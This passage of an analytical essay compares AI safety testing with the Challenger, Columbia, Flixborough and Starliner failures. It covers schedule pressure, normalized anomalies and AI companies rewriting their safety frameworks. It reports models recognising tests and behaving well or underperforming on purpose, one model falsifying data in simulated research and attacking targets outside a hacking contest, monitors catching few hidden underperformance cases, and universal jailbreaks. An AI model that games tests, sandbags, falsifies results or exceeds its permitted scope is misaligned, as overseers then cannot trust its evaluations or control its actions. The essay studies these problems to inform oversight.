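Now suppose that a harmful model recognises the test half the time and behaves well whenever it does. The test then catches only 45% of harmful models, and a pass lowers the chance of harm to just under 6%. If a harmful model always recognises the test, the chance stays at 10% no matter how often the assessor repeats the test. The score sheet looks the same in all three cases, so the assessor needs separate evidence about recognition to know how much a pass lowers the chance of harm.

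A model that recognizes it is being tested can distort tests of ability too, by deliberately doing badly if it suspects that a high score would bring restrictions. In both kinds of test, the error makes the model look safer. A company that wants to release the model gets the result it hoped for, so it has little reason to look for a mistake.

Anthropic examined whether Opus 4.6 was holding back on tests of dangerous abilities and whether it suspected during training that it was being evaluated. The researchers also tried to suppress the internal signals that represent awareness of a test, then repeated tests of the model's behaviour, honesty and knowledge of biology. They estimated how often the model was aware of a test without mentioning it. This kind of work addresses the right quantity, which is how much behaviour under test differs from behaviour elsewhere, but it depends on the researchers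 having found all the relevant signals.

Experts at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) doubted benchmark data for reasons that included gaming, under-reporting and models' awareness of being evaluated. They welcomed a move towards open-ended tests closer to real conditions, such as the simulated networks on which the UK AI Security Institute tests models' hacking ability. A more realistic test should be harder for a model to recognise, but it costs more to build, and a more capable model may still recognise it.

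### Would numbers help?

If tests are becoming less informative and verbal descriptions of risk make it hard to see how far an estimate has moved, the obvious remedy is to ask for probabilities. People who study AI risk disagree about whether anyone can give them honestly.

Since 2025, several groups have tried to estimate AI risk in numbers. Jackson and colleagues summarise a method by Murray and colleagues in which an analyst writes out a scenario step by step and uses past incidents to estimate how often people attempt it, how likely each step is to succeed, and how much damage follows. Experts then judge how an AI model with a given benchmark score would change each estimate. A computer draws random values from the experts' ranges many thousands of times to produce a range for the yearly damage. A related study by Barrett and colleagues applied this method to cyberattacks. Jackson and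 colleagues have proposed a different design, a Bayesian network, which represents how each factor changes the probability of others and is meant to show whether the total risk has crossed a limit.

A made-up attack shows what the first method offers. Criminals make 200 attempts a year, and each attempt has three steps, which succeed 50%, 40% and 10% of the time:

200 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 4 successful attacks a year

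If an AI model doubles the success rate of the last step, the total rises to 8. The calculation also shows that a defence would do most good at the last step, because that step stops most attackers.

The same example shows why critics distrust the answer. If each of the four numbers could reasonably be half or double the value given, the result could be anything from one attack in four years to 64 attacks a year. An analyst who wanted a low total could take the low end of every range without using any figure that an expert would call absurd. Jackson and colleagues add that most current risk models assume the numbers vary independently, which is rarely justified. An AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, so if the estimate for one step is too low, others probably are as well.

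Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts, some of whom doubted that the available evidence could support detailed models. More detail may give a "false sense of accuracy" when the inputs are guesses, and there is no record of AI catastrophes to check the results against. Experts also need data to calibrate their judgement, and Jackson and colleagues see the growing use of expert opinion as partly a substitute for tests that do not measure the right thing. Some researchers use language models in place of experts, which is cheaper but circular, because the systems being assessed are then used to estimate their own danger. These concessions are more credible because Jackson, Murray and Wisakanto, who all signed the paper, have each proposed a method for quantifying AI risk.

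Wisakanto and colleagues argue for broad bands instead of single figures, partly for a reason particular to AI. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and transformers and combine their known failure rates, but nobody can yet divide a neural network in this way. The researchers compare the task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

False precision is a good reason to give a range instead of a single figure, but a poor reason to go back to describing risk in words. After Challenger, a proposal published by the National Academies recommended that NASA express its confidence as a curve over the possible rates of losing a shuttle. The curve's width would show how uncertain the agency was, and NASA would present the evidence with it. An AI company could likewise put a risk between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 a year. That range is vague,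 but readers could see whether the next report changed it. "Very low" is at least as vague, and readers can't tell how wide a range it covers.

The shuttle's history gives some support to both sides. The formula for seal erosion had the false precision that critics fear. But the figure of 1 in 100,000 came from people who had stopped calculating. The Air Force could object to the Galileo study because both the failure data and the assumption that replaced it were written down. In the early 1990s, a modest analysis of the shuttle's heat-shield tiles found that 15% of them accounted for 85% of the risk from tile failure. Paté-Cornell and Dillon report that this let NASA rank the tiles for inspection before each flight, which did not require an exact estimate of the total risk.

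How a company uses a risk estimate matters. Two models of an attack may give damage estimates that differ tenfold and still show that the same safeguard would reduce the damage most. Jackson and colleagues think such agreement is often what decision-makers need. Showing that a risk is below a limit is much harder. A company that wants to release an AI model needs an upper bound on the risk, but analysts can't model every scenario, so the total from the scenarios they have modelled is at best a lower bound.

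## What schedule pressure does to testing and to decisions

Putting an upper limit on how likely a rare danger is takes many tests, and therefore time. If time runs short after an organisation has fixed a launch or release date, testers can collect less evidence and so know less about the danger. The burden of proof may also shift close to the deadline, so that the people who want to wait have to show that going ahead is unsafe, when normally the people who want to go ahead must show that it is safe.

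### What a shorter test can rule out

Suppose testers run a model n times and see no failure. The failure rate may be zero, or it may be low enough that they were lucky. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% upper limit, the testers find the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

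If a model completes 3,000 test runs without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that it fails less than 0.1% of the time. If a deadline cuts the test to 300 runs, they can only be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time. The testers report zero failures in both cases, so a reader who sees only that result won't know that the shorter test gives weaker evidence.

The shorter test is also more likely to miss something. Take a behaviour that appears once in 1,000 runs. The chance of seeing it at least once is:

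3,000 runs: 1 − 0.999^3000 = 0.95

300 runs: 1 − 0.999^300 = 0.26

Suppose a developer will accept a failure rate of up to 0.1%. The model passes after 3,000 clean runs, but 300 clean runs are too few to show whether it meets the limit. If the developer has to show that the model is safe, testing continues. If critics have to show that it is dangerous, the developer releases it. Shorter tests leave more cases unresolved, which makes the outcome depend more on who has to prove what.

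### The night before Challenger

NASA had already postponed Challenger's launch several times when it called off another attempt on 27 January 1986 because of high winds. It planned to try again at 9:38 the next morning, when forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C). Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that made the boosters, heard the forecast on the afternoon of the 27th and were soon on the phone with NASA. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later took testimony about the calls from people on both sides.

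Each joint between the segments of a booster had two rubber rings, one behind the other, to hold back the hot gas. Roger Boisjoly, one of Thiokol's seal engineers, explained that cold rubber is harder, so pushing it into a gap is like using a brick instead of a sponge. He expected the first ring to take longer to seal. This delay was dangerous because the joint opened slightly as the pressure rose, and after about 0.17 seconds the second ring was unlikely to work as a backup. He also had evidence from the coldest launch so far, in January 1985, when the seals were at 53°F (12°C) and soot blew past the first ring in both boosters. Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, recommended that NASA not launch with seals any colder than that.

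When the others on the call asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he had no data to do it with and could say only that the conditions were "away from goodness". He had been trying since October to get measurements of how quickly cold rubber springs back. Somebody pointed out that soot had also passed a seal on a launch at 75°F (24°C), which seemed to show that temperature was not the cause. Boisjoly answered that much more soot had passed on the colder flight.

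The flight records contained a better argument. The engineers had compared only the flights with damage, while the commission later compared all the earlier flights. Seals had been damaged on all four launches at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest was about 1 in 300. The engineers had about six hours between hearing the forecast and the main call, and some of their charts were handwritten. With another day or two, they might well have seen the pattern.

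Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, objected that NASA had no minimum temperature for the joints. Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without it. With a limit of 53°F, NASA might have to wait until April to launch. Some evidence supported him, since a full-size ring had sealed in two tests at 30°F, though in a test rig rather than a real joint. His colleague George Hardy said that he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's programme manager, Joe Kilminster, then asked for five minutes off the line.

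The break lasted half an hour. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, went through the case again with a sketch and photographs of the soot, but stopped when they saw they weren't persuading the managers. Jerry Mason, the senior vice-president, said the managers had to decide, and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision. They argued that the first ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far, a safety factor Feynman later compared to a cracked bridge, and that the second ring would seal if the first did not. At about 11 p.m. Kilminster rejoined the call and recommended launching.

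Lund later described to the commission how his standard had changed. Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The engineers could not prove absolutely that the motor would fail. Lund said he realised only several days later that the roles had switched, but Boisjoly had noticed during the meeting.

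Feynman, questioning Boisjoly, explained why nobody could have met that standard. The shuttle had six of these joints, and five of them held. An engineer who had somehow proved that the cold would make every seal fail would have proved something false. But a design can be far too dangerous to fly even if most of its joints hold. Suppose that each joint had a 5 in 6 chance of holding in the cold:

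(5/6)^6 = 0.33

All six would hold on only one launch in three.

The witnesses disagreed about how much pressure NASA had applied. Mason said that Marshall's remarks made little difference to him, and Hardy remembered an ordinary preflight discussion. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed itself at Marshall's urging and against the views of its engineers, "in order to accommodate a major customer". Lund's testimony is persuasive partly because he did not claim that anyone had threatened him. The hostile reception and the launch planned for the next morning were enough to make him look for the wrong kind of proof.

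The rules did little to prevent this. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, found that the managers had followed NASA's rules rather than breaking them to keep to the schedule. The commission also accepted that NASA had, procedurally, carried out its readiness reviews as planned. Thiokol put its final recommendation in writing. Mulloy needed no waiver, because no launch rule set a temperature for the joints, and he considered the matter settled at his level. The officials who made the final decision never heard of the objection. Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, thought its requirements did oblige Marshall to tell him, so the people involved disagreed about what the rules required. But an auditor checking signatures and meeting dates would have found almost everything in order.

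### A bypass pipe and a fixed date

People did ask whether Challenger's seals would hold, but at the Nypro chemical works in Flixborough, England, an equally important question never came up because of the hurry to restart production.

In March 1974 staff at the Flixborough chemical plant in England found a crack in one of six reactors in a row. They removed the reactor, joined its neighbours with a temporary pipe and had the plant running again within days. The neighbours stood at different heights, so the pipe had to bend, with flexible bellows at each end. The only drawing was a chalk sketch on the workshop floor. Staff tested the pipe for leaks, but not at the pressure at which the safety valves would open, and nobody calculated how a bent pipe between two bellows would move when the pressure rose. The post of works engineer was vacant. On 1 June the pipe gave way, a cloud of vapour exploded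 and 28 people died.

The official court of inquiry concluded that the wish to restart had led people to overlook the danger of restarting before they had found out why the reactor cracked and examined the other five. It did not believe that anyone had knowingly put production before safety. Schedule pressure had left almost no evidence of the pipe's strength, and no one objected because no one had done the work that would have given them a reason to object.

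The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found in 2003 that a deadline still more than a year away had influenced how NASA managers handled foam that broke off during shuttle launches. NASA had promised to complete the core of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and managers received a screen saver that counted down to that date. After foam struck a booster in October 2002, NASA asked for an analysis but launched two more missions before it was finished. The second was Columbia's final flight, a science mission that did not visit the station, but grounding the fleet to study the foam would have delayed the flights that did. After foam hit Columbia's wing, engineers who wanted photographs of the damage found that they had to prove the situation was unsafe, which the board contrasted with the usual requirement to prove that it was safe. The burden of proof had shifted in the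 same way before the Challenger disaster 17 years earlier.

### Starliner, always close to launch

In June 2024 NASA sent two astronauts to the space station in Starliner, a new capsule built by Boeing. Five thrusters failed on the approach, and the capsule briefly could not fully control its movement. The crew and controllers recovered four of the thrusters and docked. After months of argument, NASA brought the capsule back empty, and the astronauts came home in another company's capsule in March 2025.

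NASA published its investigation in February 2026. According to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), the investigators found that the programme had been within six months of a planned launch for 41 months of the five years before the flight, or about two-thirds of the time. The launch kept slipping a little, and a team that expects to launch within six months has little reason to start a nine-month test, even if the launch turns out to be three years away. The summary quoted by SpaceQ (2026) also states that "persistent proximity to launch" tired and stressed the workforce and "dictated a restrictive risk reduction initiative". Michigan Public (2026) reported that NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, counted more than 30 launch attempts and spoke of "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue".

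Thrusters on Boeing's Starliner capsule had failed on both earlier flights, which carried no crew, and tests before the first flight had suggested that the thrusters might get hotter than their approved limits. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without settling whether they would. While the astronauts were at the station, technical teams complained that they had too little time to study the data between meetings. Some people felt that the burden was on NASA to show that the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. One of them compared arguing against the optimists to "pushing a rock uphill".

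The investigators named three root causes: NASA's hands-off contract, weak engineering of the whole system at Boeing, and a wish to keep two companies flying crews, which led NASA to accept more risk. The schedule was not among them. Much of the evidence about pressure also comes from interviews after a well-publicised failure, when people tend to remember their doubts, but the count of 41 months does not depend on memory.

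The people who wanted to be careful did win the most important argument, and the capsule returned without a crew. During the descent another thruster failed, leaving no spare for one direction of control. The Space Review reports that losing the last thruster for that direction would have killed a crew.

### Two complaints from 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had cut the time staff and outside groups had for safety tests of its models from months to days (summarised in *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023. One current tester called the change "reckless", a remark repeated in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Another person, who had tested GPT-4, told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities emerged only two months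 into testing. If that is right, a week-long test would have missed them.

OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. So the two sides agreed that the tests took less time but disagreed about whether they were weaker. The sources were anonymous, and testers may well overrate the value of their own work. But the company gave no figures that would let outsiders compare the old tests with the new.

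Google drew criticism for making Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025, about three weeks before it published the model card (its version of a system card). Google said the release was experimental and that it had tested the model beforehand. That may be true, and a late document does not make a model more dangerous, but people were using the model for those three weeks while outsiders had no way to judge the tests.

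### What outside evaluators had to work with

By 2026 the large companies regularly let outside bodies test their models before release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) warned that these evaluators often get limited access and information, and little time, which can make their work less rigorous. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term, so a company that allows three days and one that allows three months can both claim to comply.

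The companies also differ in how they report the time they give outside testers. The Google case below is from 2025, so it is a better guide to how Google describes outside testing than to how much time it gives testers now.

| Model | Outside evaluator | Time | Version tested | Result of the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5, April 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Six hours of expert work to break the safeguards | Not the final safeguards | Could not verify the repair |
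| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | Three days | Near-final | Did not treat low rates of misbehaviour as strong evidence |
| The same | UK AI Security Institute | "Limited", with no figure | Not specified | Did not finish one set of tests |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | First access 12 days before release | Two early versions | Gave no formal assessment |
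| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Several independent groups | "A number of weeks" | A preview, not the final model | Findings apply to an earlier version |

Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes the GPT-5.5 test. In six hours, experts at the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the model's safeguards against dangerous hacking requests. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed that the final safeguards blocked every serious jailbreak they had verified. But the institute could not test the final version properly, whether for lack of time or of access, and nobody independent of the company had confirmed the fix when OpenAI released the model. The fix may have worked, and other safeguards, such as user monitoring, were still in place. Still, OpenAI treated the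 unanswered question of whether the fix worked as a reason to go ahead.

The tests of GPT-6 Astra are better documented. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that Apollo Research tested the model for deception and sabotage for three days. For two of those days, Apollo had fast access to a version whose reasoning it could read. The UK AI Security Institute ran out of time to test how well monitors could watch Astra while it worked as an agent, so it made no claim about whether the model could evade them in practice.

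The institute's other tests raised a more worrying question, which it was still running experiments to answer when OpenAI published the card and released Astra. The institute had put the model in simulated hacking contests in which internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the contest, for example by trying to slip malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the setting might be a simulation, as it was. The open question was whether it attacked only because it believed this, which would make the result much less alarming.

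OpenAI had its own evidence that Astra was better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, so it was not simply relying on the gaps in outsiders' work. It also erred on the side of caution in its biology tests. Astra scored 63% on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, below OpenAI's warning level of 80%, but it had refused to answer many of the questions. OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score to 90%. It also treated the model as High capability as a precaution, while noting that laboratory studies might later show this was unnecessary. The precaution probably had little effect on the schedule, because OpenAI had already treated earlier models, including gpt-5-thinking, as High in biology. But the company gave up a release date later that month, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

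Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 also describes testing that was limited by time. Apollo received one early version on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. It found no flagrant misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo thought it would need substantial new experiments to learn much, and expected these to take a long time. It declined to give a formal assessment, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February without one. A refusal is more useful than a weak result because it is harder to mistake for a pass.

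Anthropic disclosed that its own staff had used Opus 4.6 to debug its evaluation software "under time pressure", and acknowledged the risk that a misaligned model could interfere with the tools that measure it. In that case, the deadline affected the independence of the tests as well as their number.

### What speed and monitoring can make up for

OpenAI's argument about automation is quite strong. In its three days, Apollo ran one simulated research task on Astra 10,000 times, and the model falsified data in 17 runs. Apollo had run the same task on GPT-5.6 Sol only 100 times, which was enough because Sol falsified data in 36 of those runs. With only 100 runs on Astra, Apollo would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. In a few days of fast access, it thus found a rare behaviour that someone testing by hand for months could easily have missed. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding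 tasks from its own staff and found 34 serious cases of misbehaviour by Astra, about 1 in 1,600. With a test of 300 tasks, it would probably have found none.

Automation makes it easy to repeat a test, but repetition reveals little about situations the testers have not built. Apollo used six test environments. Suppose a model misbehaves in only 1 in 50 kinds of situation. Six environments chosen at random would include such a situation about 11% of the time, however often the testers ran each one. Sixty would include one about 70% of the time. The limit of 3/n applies to the situations the testers tried, and to others only if the model behaves the same way there. Somebody has to think of new situations, notice an odd result and work out what caused it, and much of this takes days or weeks even with help from AI. The late discoveries in GPT-4 and the experiments Apollo thought it needed for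 Opus 4.6 involved this kind of work.

More runs also do not solve the problem of a model recognising the test. In 41% of Apollo's samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one, Astra's output included a statement that the model was being evaluated. Apollo cited this and the short time it had as its reasons for concluding little from the low rates of misbehaviour.

Delaying a release also carries risk, because customers keep using the older model. An extra month of testing Astra would have meant another month of Sol. On the task where Sol falsified data in more than a third of runs, Astra did so in fewer than 1 in 500, and it had fewer than half as many serious flags on the staff's coding tasks. This is a strong argument against delay when the new model behaves better and has much the same abilities. It is weaker for Astra, which was also the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical threshold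 for hacking. Releasing it replaced a more frequent danger with one that might be more severe.

The companies also point out that they keep learning after release. With Astra, OpenAI began checking all external use where the model operates tools. If customers give a model a million tasks a day, a behaviour that appears once in 100,000 tasks will occur about ten times a day, more often than it would in any test before release. Monitoring after release works well for harm that is fairly frequent, easy to recognise and possible to undo, such as an agent deleting files without asking. The company can find the pattern, retrain the model and compensate the customer.

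Monitoring is much less useful if the first failure is the disaster. A company cannot take back instructions for a weapon once someone has them, or recall a model once it has published the weights. Monitors also miss things. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on coding tasks and hide it, the first layer of its monitoring caught about 2% of the cases. In another test, a monitor that could read everything caught every attack on a decoy system, so conspicuous misconduct is easier to detect than quiet underperformance. But a model that hides its abilities during testing is quietly underperforming, so a longer test before release would also need better methods to detect it.

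NASA also collected evidence after every shuttle launch. Ships recovered the boosters from the sea, and engineers took the joints apart and examined the seals. This is how they found the soot from the cold launch of January 1985, a year before Challenger's last flight.

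## How warnings and limits come to be redefined as acceptable

Engineers had found damage in recovered boosters long before the soot found in January 1985. On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded a rubber ring 0.28 inches thick to a depth of 0.053 inches. The design allowed for no erosion. NASA and Thiokol investigated the damage, discussed it in formal reviews, and flew the shuttle another 22 times before Challenger's last launch.

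Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. An anomaly appears that the design or rules did not allow for. Engineers explain it, managers accept it because of the explanation, and everyone then judges the next anomaly against the last one instead of the original design. Each step is small and often well documented, and nobody has to hide anything or knowingly take a reckless risk.

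### The booster seals

Thiokol's designers had expected the pressure at ignition to squeeze the booster joints tighter. Tests in 1977 showed that the joints opened slightly instead, and engineers at Marshall wrote memos calling the design unacceptable. By the end of 1982 NASA had conceded that the second O-ring might not work as a backup, which put the joint in the most serious class on the critical items list. Flying with such a part required a waiver, which NASA granted in March 1983.

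Thiokol traced the erosion to small holes in the putty that should have kept hot gas away from the rings. When two rings eroded by about 0.04 inches on the tenth flight, in February 1984, analysts calculated that the gas could not erode a ring deeper than 0.09 inches. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches cut away still held the pressure. The seals were not supposed to erode at all, but Marshall concluded in its problem records that no remedy was necessary and that the erosion need not delay future launches. Engineers now treated erosion up to a certain depth as acceptable.

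In April 1985 a ring in one of the nozzle joints eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and never sealed. The gas also damaged the second ring, which held. Engineers concluded that the first ring had probably been faulty since assembly and that the leak test had been too weak to reveal the fault, so they strengthened the test. Mulloy placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for each flight that followed. In the joints between booster segments, the kind that failed on Challenger, NASA found damage after one of the first nine flights and six of the next fifteen.

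The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that NASA and Thiokol had accepted a growing risk apparently because they "got away with it last time". This seems right about 1985 but a little harsh about 1984. A vehicle with thousands of critical parts produces anomalies on every flight, and an agency that stopped for all of them would never fly. In 1984 the engineers had proposed a cause for the erosion, worked out a limit and tested a ring slightly beyond it. When they accepted the erosion, they were therefore also making a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. Fourteen months later it proved wrong, and they changed their explanation but still allowed flights to continue.

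### Foam from the tank

NASA went through the same sequence with the foam insulation on the shuttle's external tank. The design rules prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could hit the orbiter, whose heat-shield tiles could withstand almost no impact. After the first flight, technicians had to replace more than 300 damaged tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later found that foam had come off on 65 of the 79 flights for which it had usable pictures.

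Because the orbiters kept coming home and technicians could repair the tiles, NASA came to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem. It called a problem "in-family" if the agency had seen and analysed it before. NASA came to put foam strikes in this category, although it had analysed far fewer of them than it had seen. Nobody had tested what a large piece of foam would do to the panels along the front edge of the wing. When the board's investigators fired one at a panel in July 2003, it made a hole about 16 inches across.

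After foam struck a booster in October 2002, NASA's photo analysts recommended classing the event as an in-flight anomaly, which would have brought it under closer formal review. Managers assigned an ordinary action item instead. They cleared the next launch with a chart stating that the tank was "safe to fly with no new concerns", largely because nothing about the tank had changed and foam had not endangered an earlier flight. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing Columbia's last mission, reread that argument during the flight and called it "lousy" in an email, but her team still treated the foam strike on Columbia as a maintenance matter.

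### How much a clean record proves

Before Challenger's last flight, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. Suppose that the true risk was 1 in 100 per flight, as the engineers told Feynman, or 1 in 100,000, as the managers did. The chance of 24 safe flights would be:

(1 − 0.01)^24 = 0.79

(1 − 0.00001)^24 = 0.9998

The record fits the managers' figure better, but only by 0.9998 ÷ 0.79, or about 1.3 to 1. Someone who began with odds of 10 to 1 in favour of the engineers should still have given them about 8 to 1 after all 24 flights. A much longer record would not have settled the matter quickly either:

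| Flights without a loss | Chance if the risk is 1 in 100 | Chance if the risk is 1 in 100,000 | Odds in favour of the lower figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 79% | 99.98% | 1.3 to 1 |
| 112 | 32% | 99.9% | 3.1 to 1 |
| 300 | 5% | 99.7% | 20 to 1 |

The middle row roughly matches NASA's position on foam before Columbia's last mission, when shuttles had launched 112 times and foam had never destroyed one. Before Challenger, NASA launched at most nine shuttles a year, and at that rate 300 flights would have taken 33 years.

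Counting all 24 flights also overstates the evidence that the seals were safe. Only the seven flights with damaged joints tested whether a damaged joint would hold. If such damage led to disaster one time in ten, all seven flights would still avoid disaster 48% of the time. The damage was strong evidence that the joint did not work as its designers had intended, so managers who cited the clean record were relying on the weaker evidence.

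AI companies also argue from past experience. Anthropic bases its conclusion that severe hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" on four claims, one of which draws on its earlier models. It rates such misalignment only "unlikely" on that evidence, and lists as a limitation that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Past experience is weaker evidence for AI models than it was for the shuttle, which was the same vehicle from one flight to the next. If each new generation of models had a 1 in 10 chance of causing a catastrophe, there would still be a 59% chance that five generations in a row caused none.

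A clean record provides little evidence about a harm that requires an ability no earlier model had. It is much better evidence about harms that could arise in any ordinary conversation, because customers have billions of those conversations.

### Jailbreaks that do not stop a release

A universal jailbreak is a kind of anomaly, because the filters are meant to prevent it. In tests for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026, hired attackers spent 1,375 hours on one of the filters and found six complete universal jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) also reports that the UK AI Security Institute developed one in about ten hours. OpenAI judged the six "not blocking and will be remediated". In April 2026, the institute broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours, and OpenAI again repaired the fault and went ahead with the release.

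This resembles the seals in 1984, except that the rings were never supposed to erode, whereas OpenAI expects its filter to leak and relies on account monitoring and bans to catch people who get through. Accepting a leak is reasonable if those layers work when the filter fails. If OpenAI had said in advance how many hours a jailbreak should take to find, it could tell when a result was worse than it had allowed for and therefore more worrying. The card gives no such figure. Two cases are also too few to show a trend.

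### When a company rewrites the limit

NASA kept its rule against debris and stopped applying it. AI companies can change the rule itself, since they write their own frameworks. The main revisions up to February 2026 went in both directions:

| Revision | Before | After | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Persuasion is a tracked danger | Persuasion falls outside the framework | Looser |
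| OpenAI, April 2025 | Nuclear and radiological dangers are tracked | They are a subject for research | Looser |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No provision for what rivals do | OpenAI may adjust safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones | Looser, with conditions |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No specific rule for internal use of models with High hacking ability | Large-scale internal use needs safeguards against misalignment | Stricter |
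| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | No threshold for harmful manipulation | A threshold for it | Stricter |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No training or release of dangerous models without adequate safeguards | A promise to delay in two defined situations | Looser |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Reports tied to particular models | Regular Risk Reports on the models together | Stricter |

OpenAI said it removed persuasion because the category did not fit its definition of severe harm, which is death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also argued that many of persuasion's risks need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and said it would address them through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Critics told Fortune (2025) that the change made mandatory testing for disinformation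 voluntary. OpenAI had already rated several models Medium for persuasion, one step below the level that would have barred their release under the old rules.

OpenAI moved nuclear dangers to the new research category because nobody can study them fully without access to classified information. It planned to prioritize them over radiological dangers within that category because it expected the nuclear risks to be far more severe.

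OpenAI later addressed both subjects in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements. The framework covers harmful manipulation and nuclear and radiological weapons, as well as loss of control over AI. But in September, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had not published the risk ratings the framework calls for with any major model released since. OpenAI told her it was confident that it complied with the law.

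The clause about rivals drew separate criticism, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that to use the clause, the company must first "rigorously confirm" that the situation has changed, publicly admit that it is adjusting its safeguards, judge that overall risk does not meaningfully increase, and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions do restrain OpenAI, but a rival's dangerous release raises the level of risk against which OpenAI measures its own contribution. If OpenAI then relaxes its safeguards a little, the next company can measure its contribution against a still higher level, and each can truthfully report that it added very little risk.

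Google DeepMind similarly wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on" whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The company reasoned that its precautions would protect society only if others took them too. In September 2025, it added manipulation to the framework and extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its thresholds for AI research.

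Anthropic made the largest change. Since 2023 it had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without "safety and security measures that will keep risks below acceptable levels". The February 2026 version of its policy replaced that promise with the current, narrower commitment to delay, because Anthropic feared that pausing alone would help careless rivals. Chris Painter of METR warned that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Anthropic offered more disclosure about risk in exchange, including the Risk Reports and outside review, but fewer findings now require it to stop.

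An earlier and smaller revision raises a sharper question, because Anthropic relaxed a rule just before it would have had to comply with it. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026) recounts that in May 2025 Anthropic became the first developer to announce that it was stepping up its safeguards under its own framework. It could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, so it applied the stricter standard as a precaution. About a week earlier, it had narrowed that standard so that it no longer had to protect the model's weights from its most sophisticated insiders. The old rule may well have been unrealistic, since few companies could keep determined insiders out.

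### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A company can also keep a rule's wording but interpret it narrowly. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. It solved 80% of a set of simulated network attacks, compared with 53% for its predecessor, and passed the warning level on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold, but it applied the High safeguards against misuse because it could not rule that out.

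OpenAI's framework requires a model that is High for cybersecurity to also have "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" before "large-scale internal deployment". These safeguards should catch a model that deceives its operators or sabotages their work. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had not put them in place and had therefore broken California's SB-53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

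OpenAI replied that the rule applied only to models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. In the system card, it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in future versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, responded, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

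The framework's plain wording favours the Midas Project. The disputed safeguard carries no condition about long-range autonomy, although OpenAI attached other conditions in the same list, such as "for external deployment". OpenAI's reading still has some basis in the text. The framework lists dangers beside their matching safeguards, and it describes a model evading OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. A separate entry calls for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model has both long-range autonomy and a High rating, which would be partly redundant if a High rating for hacking were enough.

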